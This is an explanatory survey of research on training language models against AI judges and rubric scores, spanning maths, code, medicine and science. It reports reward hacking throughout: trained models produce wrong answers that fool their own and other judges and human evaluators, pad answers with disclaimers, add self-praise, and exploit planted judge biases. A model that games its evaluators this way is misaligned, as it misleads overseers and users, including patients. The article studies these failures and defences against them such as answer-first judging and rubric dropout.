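The problems came from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. In each round, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions, then scored every answer from 0 to 1. The scoring prompt included the question, the answer and the working, but no reference solution. Answers that scored at least 0.5 were accepted. Zhou then trained the model on pairs of accepted and rejected answers to the same question, using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model.

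Zhou's reference measure was a program that checked the model's final answers to 1,319 fresh questions against the published solutions. Those solutions never appeared in a prompt and played no part in training, so the model could not adapt to them.

Over two rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's acceptance rate rose from 0.716 to 0.938, averaged over three runs, while its accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The *judge–truth gap*, acceptance minus accuracy, grew from 0.51 to 0.74. More than two-thirds of the final gap existed before training, because the untrained judge already accepted 65% of wrong answers.

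Since the same model wrote and judged the answers, training might only have made it a more lenient judge. Zhou tested this by keeping the original model as the judge and giving it the trained model's answers. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge's false-positive rate still rose from 0.65 to 0.89, so the answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers it accepted were shorter than before and cleanly laid out, but their arithmetic was faulty. Checking correctness shows that the higher scores didn't reflect more correct answers, but it doesn't show whether the answers became more alike.

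In the control run described in the first section, which rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the gap changed by less than 0.01. This suggests that the reward is the cause.

Zhou repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma-3-12B as writer and judge. Three of five runs showed the same inflation and two showed none, so it isn't inevitable. Gemma's inflated answers grew longer, whereas Qwen's had grown shorter, so a correction for length would not have worked for both models.

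### Accuracy sets the ceiling

Zhou deliberately lowered the model's accuracy on GSM8K to 20%, which is very low even for a small model, by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and requiring a short structured answer. The questions stayed the same, but there were far more wrong answers that the judge could accept.

A little algebra shows why that matters. Let a be the model's accuracy, f the judge's false-positive rate and m the share of correct answers that the judge rejects. The judge accepts most of the correct answers and some of the wrong ones:

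acceptance = a(1 − m) + (1 − a)f

Subtracting a from both sides gives the gap:

gap = (1 − a)f − am

Before training, a was 0.209, f was 0.651 and m was 0.036, so the gap was 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036, or 0.51. Because f cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − a, so a judge cannot overstate the accuracy of a model that is usually right by much.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
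|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning suppressed | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning suppressed | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning allowed | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3-4B, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 |

The bound is mostly arithmetic, since no judge can accept more than 100% of answers, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. The table uses accuracy before training, so the bound could fail only if training made the model less accurate. How close the gap came to the bound is more informative. It reached 93% of the bound with reasoning suppressed and about half with reasoning allowed. On the factual questions the gap was slightly negative, meaning the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

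The small gap in the third row comes from a single run on modified questions and is only partly reassuring. The gap is small because there were fewer wrong answers, but the judge still accepted 54% of them.

Benchmark difficulty alone does not predict the gap. On hard competition problems, Qwen3-4B with reasoning was right 64% of the time, and its gap before training was only 0.086. The danger is greatest where a model is often wrong and its judge is lenient. Frontier models now solve GSM8K easily, but developers tend to train models on tasks the models cannot yet do reliably.

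### Errors that convince other judges

Zhou had several held-out judges assess the 4B model's answers from before and after training, which tests whether a different judge would catch what the model missed when judging itself. The figures below come from the run with the least transfer.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model's own verdicts) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
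| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although training used only Qwen3-4B's verdicts. Llama's acceptance rate for wrong answers rose least, but it also accepted fewer correct answers than before (65%, down from 75%), so it could barely distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

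The last row shows results for a panel that accepts an answer only if judges from three model families agree. After training, it accepted 55% of the wrong answers and 64% of the correct ones, so its approval was very weak evidence that an answer was correct. Averaged over three runs, it accepted 65% of the wrong answers.

Zhou then used the panel's unanimous verdict as the training reward. The panel's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 73%, with no change in accuracy. Qwen3-14B, which was not part of that reward, accepted 85% of the wrong answers, up from 56%.

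*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models often favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning, and that checking by a model from another family is often more useful than self-checking. Zhou's panel, however, was no better than Qwen3-4B alone at telling right from wrong, even before training. The panel was stricter, but both accepted correct answers 31 percentage points more often than wrong ones.

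### Why unanimity fails

If the three judges had erred independently, the chance of all three accepting a wrong answer would be the product of their separate rates, 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 0.47. The panel would then have accepted about 497 of the trained model's wrong answers, rather than the 581 it did accept. Shared errors therefore account for some of the panel's failure, but even independent judges with these rates would have accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Training against one judge raised all three rates, which is the larger problem.

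Zhou's explanation is that judges without a reference solution all respond to how plausible an answer looks. Suppose half of a model's wrong answers look convincing, and each judge accepts 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Each judge then accepts half of the wrong answers overall. If three judges erred independently at that rate, all three would accept 12.5% of wrong answers. Because these judges all respond to plausibility, all three accept 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.1³, or 36.5%.

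Now suppose training makes nine in ten wrong answers convincing. The panel then accepts 66% of all wrong answers, although no judge has changed. A majority vote would accept 88%.

Zhou proves a general version of this result for every voting rule under which an extra vote to accept can never turn an acceptance into a rejection. If each judge is more likely to accept a more plausible answer, making wrong answers more plausible cannot lower the panel's false-positive rate. The proof does not cover judges that respond to something other than plausibility, such as the result of running the code.

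Judges also share errors when nobody has optimised anything against them. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula for panels in the first section, nine such judges are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above 2.6.

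When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time. The whole panel scored 72.0%, against 71.8% for its best member, and on two similar datasets the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. This comparison slightly favors the single judge, because a developer needs human labels to find out which judge is best. Kohli also included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

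Newer judges show a similar pattern. In autumn 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on essays, dialogues and chatbot answers that people had rated (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*). They compared these judges with Jev, a classifier-like model that returns probabilities without written reasoning. Despite this difference in design, the LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time on 84 of Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent.

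The median verdict never significantly beat the best single judge. On all seven sets with graded ratings, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions missing from the judges' rubrics, which would push every judge in the same direction. Whatever the cause, close agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right, including when a panel of judges serves as a reference measure.

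### Human evaluators

People can also become worse at spotting a model's errors after it has been trained for approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two older models, Llama-2-7B on questions about long passages and Deepseek-Coder-7B on programming problems. They used rewards that imitated human approval, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer or ten to check a program. Their approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while correctness barely improved. Their false-positive rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one reward for question answering, from 46.7% to 70.2% under another, and from 29.6% to 47.9% for programs. The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote.

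The question-answering results are in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) reports that the training code cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of questions became unanswerable. The reward models received none of the passages. Chandna and colleagues reran one setting with full passages and a newer model, and training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% with no sign of reward hacking. They also found no hacking when they used the newer model with the shortened passages, so the original effect seems fragile. They did not repeat the human study. The programming results are less affected, although the training code also cut off roughly a third of those prompts.

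A judge that lacks the relevant material can also make outputs worse in other loops. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had models revise their work on the advice of a judge that could not see the instructions the models had to follow. The share of instructions met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the models to revise, with no feedback, raised it to 87%.

### Answering before judging

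Zhou first tried to fix the judge by telling it to solve each problem itself and to reject the answer if unsure. On a sample of 128 questions, the judge still accepted 71.9% of the trained model's wrong answers.

The next version required the judge to write its own answer before comparing it with the model's, and to accept only if the two matched. The model's answer stayed visible throughout. The false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012, and the judge's own answer was right 97% of the time. *Answer-first judging* also worked for Llama-3.1-8B, whose false-positive rate fell to 0.035.

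A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so its false-positive rate cannot exceed its own error rate on those questions. Qwen3-4B could solve about 93% of the problems, which puts the limit at about 0.07. The judge that was only told to solve the problem had a false-positive rate ten times that limit, so it cannot have been working independently. Zhou concludes that seeing the answer biased the judge towards it, an effect known as anchoring.

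Part of the improvement may simply come from giving the judge room to reason. The original judge had to return a short structured verdict, with the score before the explanation. The instruction to solve the problem first seems to have kept that format, which would have left the judge no space to work through the problem. Room to reason evidently made a large difference in Zhou's experiment, where the same 4B model was right about 20% of the time as a writer without reasoning and over 90% of the time as a solver. Answer-first judging gives the judge room to reason and also makes it commit to an answer, so a developer can use it without knowing which matters more.

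Hiding the model's answer from the judge altogether worked about as well. On the full test set, the judge accepted 1% of wrong answers and 97% of correct ones. When Zhou used these verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs. Accuracy stayed flat, so the new reward prevented the inflation without making the model better at mathematics. In a case like this, a developer who wants correct answers would do better to use the judge's own.

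### Hidden tests for code

Zhou also tested selection without any training, on code and with reasoning allowed. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and judged them itself. Hidden unit tests were the reference. The gap between the judge's acceptance and the test results grew from 0.20 with one candidate per problem to 0.588 with 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

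A larger pool makes the judge more likely to approve at least one program, even if none of them works. The pass rate may therefore have stayed flat partly because all 16 programs were wrong on some problems, so even a perfect judge could not have picked a working one.

The wording of the judge's instructions also had a large effect. Llama-3.1-8B judged the same 1,920 programs under strict and lenient instructions. It was too harsh under the strict ones, with a gap of −0.106, and had a gap of 0.722 under the lenient ones.

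A panel of three judges did better on code than on mathematics. Before any selection, the panel unanimously accepted 16% of wrong programs, while the strictest judge alone accepted 26%. The panel's rate was still 2.4 times what independent errors would have produced.

Two correct programs can look different, so a judge cannot just check whether its own program matches the candidate. Zhou had the judge commit to a sketch of its own algorithm before scoring. This reduced the gap for Qwen3-8B from 0.378 to 0.227 with 16 candidates, and Qwen3-14B did no better. For Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong, the gap grew from 0.588 to 0.637. Requiring a complete program instead of a sketch gave similar results.

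### Tasks without a single answer

Answer-first judging requires that the judge can solve the task and that the task has one right answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) examined the first requirement with older models on mathematics, reasoning and finance questions. On questions GPT-4o could not answer, its agreement score with human graders was 0.21. The score rose to 0.24 when GPT-4o was given its own answer as a reference, and to 0.67 when it was given a human-written one. A judge's own answer is therefore of little use on questions it cannot solve, which are the ones where a developer most needs help.

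The second requirement rules out most writing. Kumar and colleagues gave judges a correct reference answer and measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty items flagged and the share of sound items left alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The reference raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 to 0.919 on questions with one correct answer, but did not improve it on news summaries (0.565 without the reference and 0.552 with it).

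Even when the judge had the article, adding the reference summary lowered its balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618, because it flagged many more correct sentences. Kumar and colleagues think the judge treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported, although a good summary can select different facts.

Those references were human-written, and the result comes from one judge and one collection of summaries. But a judge that wrote its own summary first would probably make the same mistake. This would be worse in a loop, because the judge would reject sound summaries for differing from its own and the generator would learn to write the judge's version. Zhou suggests that for open-ended tasks the judge could commit to a rubric or a set of tests instead of an answer, but leaves this for future work.

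## Training on rubric scores in medicine and science

A medical question seldom has one right answer that a judge could work out, so answer-first judging is of little use here. Many developers instead have a judge score each answer against a rubric and train the generator on the total. Some have trained models to write research plans in the same way. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a Scale AI study published in May, distinguishes two ways this kind of training can go wrong. In a *judge error*, the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, which a better judge can fix. In a *rubric omission*, the judge applies every criterion correctly but the rubric leaves out something that matters, so a better judge doesn't help.

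### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion in a question's rubric has a weight w, which is positive for things the answer should do and negative for things it should avoid. The judge gives each criterion a verdict g, which is 1 if the criterion describes the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is:

R = [Σ w·g over positive criteria + Σ |w|·(1 − g) over negative criteria] / Σ |w| over all criteria

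Suppose someone asks about a headache after a fall, and the rubric has three criteria: the answer explains when to seek urgent care (weight 5), names two possible causes (3) and contains a false statement (−2). A short, accurate answer explains when to seek care but names only one cause. It earns 5 points for the advice and 2 for avoiding falsehoods, so its reward is 7/10. A longer answer also explains when to seek care and names a second cause, but it makes a false claim. It earns 5 points for the advice and 3 for the causes, so its reward is 8/10. The longer answer gets the higher reward even though it misinforms the reader, and further false claims would not lower that reward, because the answer has already lost the 2 points for avoiding falsehoods.

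In the Scale AI experiments, every weight was positive, so a criterion against false claims was worded as "contains no incorrect statements". Withholding points for a false claim is arithmetically equivalent to giving false claims a negative weight.

### The exploitation rate

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an older open model, on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, about 19,800 science questions. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training shifted it towards the answers that scored above the average of the 16. A single judge scored all the answers in each training run, either GPT-4o-mini (the weak judge) or GPT-OSS-120B (the strong judge), which costs much more to use.

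A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no influence on training, then marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Before training, the strong judge agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both fields, and the weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

The *exploitation rate* measures how much of the model's newly earned credit comes from errors by the training judge. Every 25 training steps, the researchers list the criteria that the training judge credits now but did not at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the judge newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the panel unanimously rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

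Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Repeating the weak-judge medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter models produced a similar rise of about 25 percentage points.

The rate can rise without the answers getting worse, because errors make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement runs out. The panel's score for the medical model trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38, then slipped to 0.36 while the training judge's score kept rising.

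HealthBench provides a check that also scores by rubric, but with different rubrics, written by doctors, and a different grader, GPT-4.1. The untrained model scored 0.214. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. Both models finished well above the untrained score.

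The panel's verdicts can be wrong, and its members may share errors, as judges from different families did on mathematics. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the judges with medical and science experts on other answers. On macro-F1, which gives passes and failures equal weight, the panel members scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, the strong training judge 80, and the weak one about 75. By this measure the strong judge is as good as the panel members, so some of the "exploitation" found under it may be disagreement between equally good judges. The exploitation found under the weak judge is more reliable evidence, because that judge scored below every panel member.

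### Three recurring judge errors

The researchers had GPT-5.4 explain the training judge's error in each of 53,447 rejected credits, then grouped the explanations. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them, such as one that gave a dose but not the required warning. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer only implied. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related idea or a mere mention of the topic in place of the specific claim.

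The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions, which hardly changed during training. All three favour an answer that mentions a subject without saying exactly what the criterion requires, so a model can raise its score by mentioning more subjects.

A generator can also gain rubric points by stating that its answer is correct. *OPD Before RL* (October 2026) describes answers that did this and scored 0.83 on average. When a judge regraded them under instructions to ignore such statements and quote supporting text for each content criterion, the average fell to 0.42. Most of the drop came from the regrading itself, before a further check of the quotations.

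### A warning from the model's own probabilities

Running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no judge. They show the generator the rubric along with the question and have it write ten answers. They then calculate how probable the generator finds each answer with the rubric in view and without it:

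gap = average of [log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | question, rubric)], per token

The gap is normally negative because the answers were written with access to the rubric. It moves towards zero as the generator, which sees only the question, learns to write as if it had the rubric.

In all four main runs, the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Under the weak judge it then stalled or widened, while the training judge's score did not indicate that training should stop. The gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 or more, but two quantities that both rise and level off would do so anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. The practical benefit was modest. In the weak-judge medical runs, stopping where the training judge's score peaked left the panel's score between 0.45% and 1.81% below its highest value, compared with at most 0.13%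 when the gap was used to decide when to stop.

With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained model scored 0.75 on the medical questions, about twice the best score training achieved without it. Much of what the model lacked was evidently knowledge of which points the rubric would reward, rather than medical knowledge. The gap between scores with and without the rubric measures how much of that knowledge the model has acquired, so it cannot show whether the rubric is missing something.

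### Better by the rubric, worse overall

To look for rubric omissions, the researchers compared the original model's answers to 500 medical questions with those of the model trained under the strong judge. The same three frontier models judged each pair of answers twice, once with the rubric and once without. They preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they didn't.

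These are the average ratings the panel gave without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Because the same models gave both sets of verdicts, the reversal must come from what they were asked to assess. But the "rubric-free" prompt itself favors shorter answers. It lists conciseness among five qualities to assess and instructs the judge to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. It also grades factual correctness by the number of errors, so an answer twice as long with the same proportion of errors gets a lower mark. Some of the preference for the original model was therefore built into the prompt, and no doctor rated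 these pairs.

The result still counts against the rubric, since most readers would want a medical answer to be accurate and to the point. GPT-5.4's overall ratings fell under both judges, but less under the strong one. In medicine, they fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong judge. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

### Why the answers grow longer

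Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. A rubric writer can list the facts an answer should contain but can hardly list every way the answer might mislead.

During training, the share of presence criteria met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The share met rose most for safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. For specific factual claims, which carried half the weight, it rose only from 21.1% to 33.7%. A model can add much the same disclaimer to every answer without knowing the specific facts that the factual criteria require.

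Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters on average. They also contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. As a model met more presence criteria on a given question, the proportion of its claims that were false hardly changed, but the number rose, and the number also matters to a patient who acts on the answer.

Longer answers can score higher even when the judge has no preference for length itself. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that, within a question, longer answers scored higher with all six judges tested. Yet one model's answers were 2.3 times as long as another's and scored almost the same on average (0.868 against 0.875). The judges gave credit for the criteria an answer covered, and covering more of them usually takes more words.

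Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that these patterns are correlations. *ConRub-Med* (August 2026) comes closer to testing the cause because it changed the scoring. One version only gave credit for each criterion met, while the other also deducted credit for incorrect content. The version with deductions earned a lower training reward (about 0.75 against 0.78 to 0.80) but averaged higher on medical benchmarks (51.51 against 49.26), and its answers were the shortest of the variants compared.

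*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes one case that shows what this incentive can do. A user had neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, and the rubric had 32 separate criteria. The model trained on rubrics of this kind wrote 10,890 characters and, according to the judge, failed two broader criteria, one of which was directing the user to urgent in-person care. A model trained on broader criteria met both in 5,277 characters. Training on broader criteria did slightly worse on literature reviews, where readers may want every method listed.

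Training on rubric scores does not always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training on human-written rubrics shortened health answers from 683 tokens to 425, and training on the paper's own reusable criteria shortened them to 364. The original model may have been wordier than necessary. The paper also warns that a model can still exploit its judge with short answers.

### Planting a bias and timing its discovery

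In ordinary training, researchers can't tell exactly when a generator starts exploiting its judge, because they don't know all the judge's biases. CHERRL, a training environment Wang and colleagues built in June 2026, avoids this problem by adding a known bias. One judge scores each answer against the rubric from 0 to 1. A second judge looks only for a chosen feature, and answers that have it get a bonus of 0.5. The rubric score without the bonus serves as the reference measure. Two of the researchers checked it by hand at 24 sampled training steps, and their scores differed from it by 0.095 on average.

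They trained Qwen3-4B on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instructions with detailed requirements. They planted one preference at a time: for certain words, a polite or reassuring tone, self-praise, or a fixed structure. By their definition, exploitation begins when the average bonus has passed a threshold and the feature is common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often.

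To explain the timing, they calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. The ratio is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a poor answer does. If the feature appears in a fifth of good answers (odds of 0.25) and a third of poor ones (odds of 0.5), the ratio is 0.5.

| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began | Benchmark score after training |
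|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Structure | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

Within each task, the higher the odds ratio, the sooner exploitation began. Training reinforces whole answers, including any features they contain. When a feature tends to appear in good answers, rewarding quality also makes the feature more common, so more answers receive the bonus and training reinforces the feature further. When the feature tends to appear in poor answers, the reward for quality discourages it. None of the planted features was much more common in good answers than in poor ones, so the evidence mostly shows that exploitation takes longer to begin when the judge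 favors a feature associated with poor answers.

There were only six runs, and the size of the bonus also affected when exploitation began. For certain words on HealthBench, it began at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3 and at step 70 with a bonus of 1.

The model did not exploit the judge's bias in two further runs, one with the tone preference on VerInstruct and the other with the structure preference on HealthBench. Wang and colleagues suggest that these features were too rare for the model to discover in the time available. Even a strong bias can therefore do no damage in a short training run, so a developer who sees no harm can't conclude that the judge is unbiased.

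Without a planted bias, training raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4 and the instruction-following score from 31.7 to 33.3. Every exploited bias left the model below those results, and self-praise left it well below the untrained model. Self-praise took the longest to find and did the most harm, perhaps because it was the bias most at odds with good answers. Scores on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark with a pairwise LLM judge, fell little for several of the affected models, so that benchmark could have hidden the damage.

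Wang and colleagues also gave training logs to an agent that could compare answers from different steps but could not see the two judges' separate scores. The best version of the agent located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. A simpler monitor that examined sampled steps one at a time missed three of the six cases, because a friendly closing phrase looks suspicious only when every answer has one.

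### Dropping criteria at random

A generator benefits most from a shortcut that the judge rewards at every training step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) removes a random part of each rubric at every step, so that the generator can't rely on any one criterion. The judge scores all answers to the same question with the same reduced rubric, which keeps their scores comparable. The method requires no extra judge calls.

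They trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted as a held-out judge on questions from two other benchmarks, HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The results for the 8-billion-parameter model, in per cent, were:

| Field | Criteria dropped | Highest held-out score | Average, steps 400–600 | Criteria wrongly credited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
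| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4 |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9 |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2 |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3 |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8 |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5 |

Dropping half the criteria raised the late average by 2 points in medicine and 7 in science. This slowed the decline but did not prevent it, and the science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping ordinary training when the model peaked would have produced a better model than training to the end with dropout, but a developer would have needed a held-out judge, or a measure like the self-internalization gap, to know when to stop.

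Dropout did not always help in medicine. On the medical rubrics, dropping 60% did slightly worse than dropping none, and the smallest model gained nothing from dropping half. Each setting had only one run, so these small differences could be chance.

Duplicate criteria weaken the method. If two criteria ask for nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, both are removed only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to half the time, and it improved the held-out score further in both fields. A model trained with extra weight on the criteria that best separate the answers did worse, averaging 27.0 in medicine compared with 28.2 for ordinary training.

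The study also shows the clearest sign of convergence among these experiments. Late in ordinary training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content. On the science questions, every late answer ran to the length limit, so some of the fall in the held-out score may come from answers that stop mid-sentence. Entropy, a measure of how varied the model's word choices are, averaged 0.295 in the late science training without dropout and 0.347 with it. Answers became more alike as the held-out score fell, and dropout reduced both effects, although Yang and colleagues did not directly measure how similar answers to different questions were.

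### Repairing the rubric

Dropout can't supply criteria that are missing from the rubric. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing criteria before training starts. One agent writes a bad answer that gets full marks, and another revises the rubric to catch it. For example, an answer that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks if the rubric's only criterion is naming the capital of France. After up to seven rounds, scoring with the repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best competing method. Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

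A rubric written by a language model can also contain a wrong criterion. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested this in September with questions that the supplied evidence could not answer. One question required the exact probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, although the documents reported no prevention trials. A rubric written by a Claude Sonnet model awarded full marks on one criterion for "0.0%", which treated the lack of trials as proof of no effect. An answer asserting 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer that explained the lack of evidence scored 36.

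Rubrics written by eleven recent models scored an unsupported answer at least as high as the honest one in 8% to 26% of 150 such tasks, depending on the model. On 45 harder tasks, the lowest rate was 36%, but rubrics that followed a checked list of permitted and forbidden claims never made this error. These rates depend heavily on the model that decides which answers are unsupported. Changing only that model's configuration raised the rate for one rubric-writing model from 33% to 76%.

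### What written criteria can't capture

Even a careful rubric might miss something that people value but cannot put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested this idea in October on 2.8 million texts and the choices people had made about them, such as upvotes, prizes and paper acceptances. They searched for written criteria and automated checks that predicted those choices, then trained one model on the resulting scores and a second on both the scores and the texts. Whatever the second model predicted beyond the first reflects preferences that the criteria had not captured.

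For upvotes on short stories, the criteria-based model ranked the preferred story higher 66.5% of the time, and the full model did so 79.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the criteria accounted for 16.5 of the 29.2 points above chance, or 57% of the predictable preference. Written criteria accounted for at least 85% of the predictable preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% in humour, fiction and peer review. Better wording, stronger judges and further searching did not close the gap between the two models.

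The preferences that written criteria leave out affect which text is selected. In 13 of 16 tasks, the full model was more likely than the criteria-based model to pick the text people had chosen. The gap was 17 percentage points for highly cited papers and 6 for upvoted stories. When machine-written candidates were added, the full model's top-ranked text scored around the 70th percentile on the written criteria, while the criteria-based model's top-ranked text scored around the 60th percentile under the full model. Selecting by written criteria therefore seems to sacrifice more of people's unwritten preferences than selecting with the full model sacrifices on the written criteria, though both models could be wrong about what people would like.

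Spangher and colleagues' study supports the claim that rubrics leave something out, but it doesn't show that this explains the medical results, because it included no medical tasks and no training run. They also do not claim that the gap consists of knowledge nobody could express. Upvotes and citations reflect popularity as well as quality. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the trained answers declined most in conciseness, relevance and factual correctness, all of which the rubric-free prompt describes in a sentence or two. A rubric writer could have included them and given them enough weight to matter.

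## Rewarding variety, and where sameness comes from

Training on a judge's scores can make answers more alike, so a developer might ask the judge to reward variety too. Lee, Kim and colleagues tried this with mathematics problems in *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (June 2026). They wanted models to find different ways of solving a problem, not just reword the same solution. They count two correct solutions as different approaches if they use different mathematical tools (algebra or geometry, for example), set the problem up differently or look at it from a different viewpoint.

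The usual measures of variety compare wording, equations or *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Lee and colleagues found that light rewording could make two copies of one solution look further apart than two solutions that take different approaches.

Rewarding varied wording didn't preserve variety of approach. Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small older model, with a bonus for varied wording. Before training, 16 correct solutions to a problem used an average of 2.30 different approaches. After training, the average was 1.61 across three runs, compared with 1.71 after training for correctness alone. The wording became more varied between training steps 25 and 100, but 81% of that gain came from pairs of solutions that used the same approach.

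Varying the approach can make majority voting more accurate. When GPT-4o-mini wrote 16 solutions to a problem, the most common answer was right 65.2% of the time if all the solutions followed one approach and 71.6% if they followed four.

### A reward for less common approaches

For the main experiment, a judge sorted the correct solutions to each problem into groups by approach. Each solution then earned a bonus that shrank with n, the number of solutions in its group. The researchers tried three formulas:

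- square root: 1/√n
- smoothed square root: √(3/(n + 2))
- linear: 1/n

Suppose a model writes eight correct solutions. If they all take the same approach, the square-root formula gives each one 0.35, or 2.8 in total. If they split evenly between two approaches, each gets 0.5 and the total is 4. The model can also reach 4 by writing up a single approach in two ways that the judge mistakes for different approaches. In early trials, the judge had separated solutions that differed only in notation or layout, so Lee and colleagues instructed it to merge doubtful cases.

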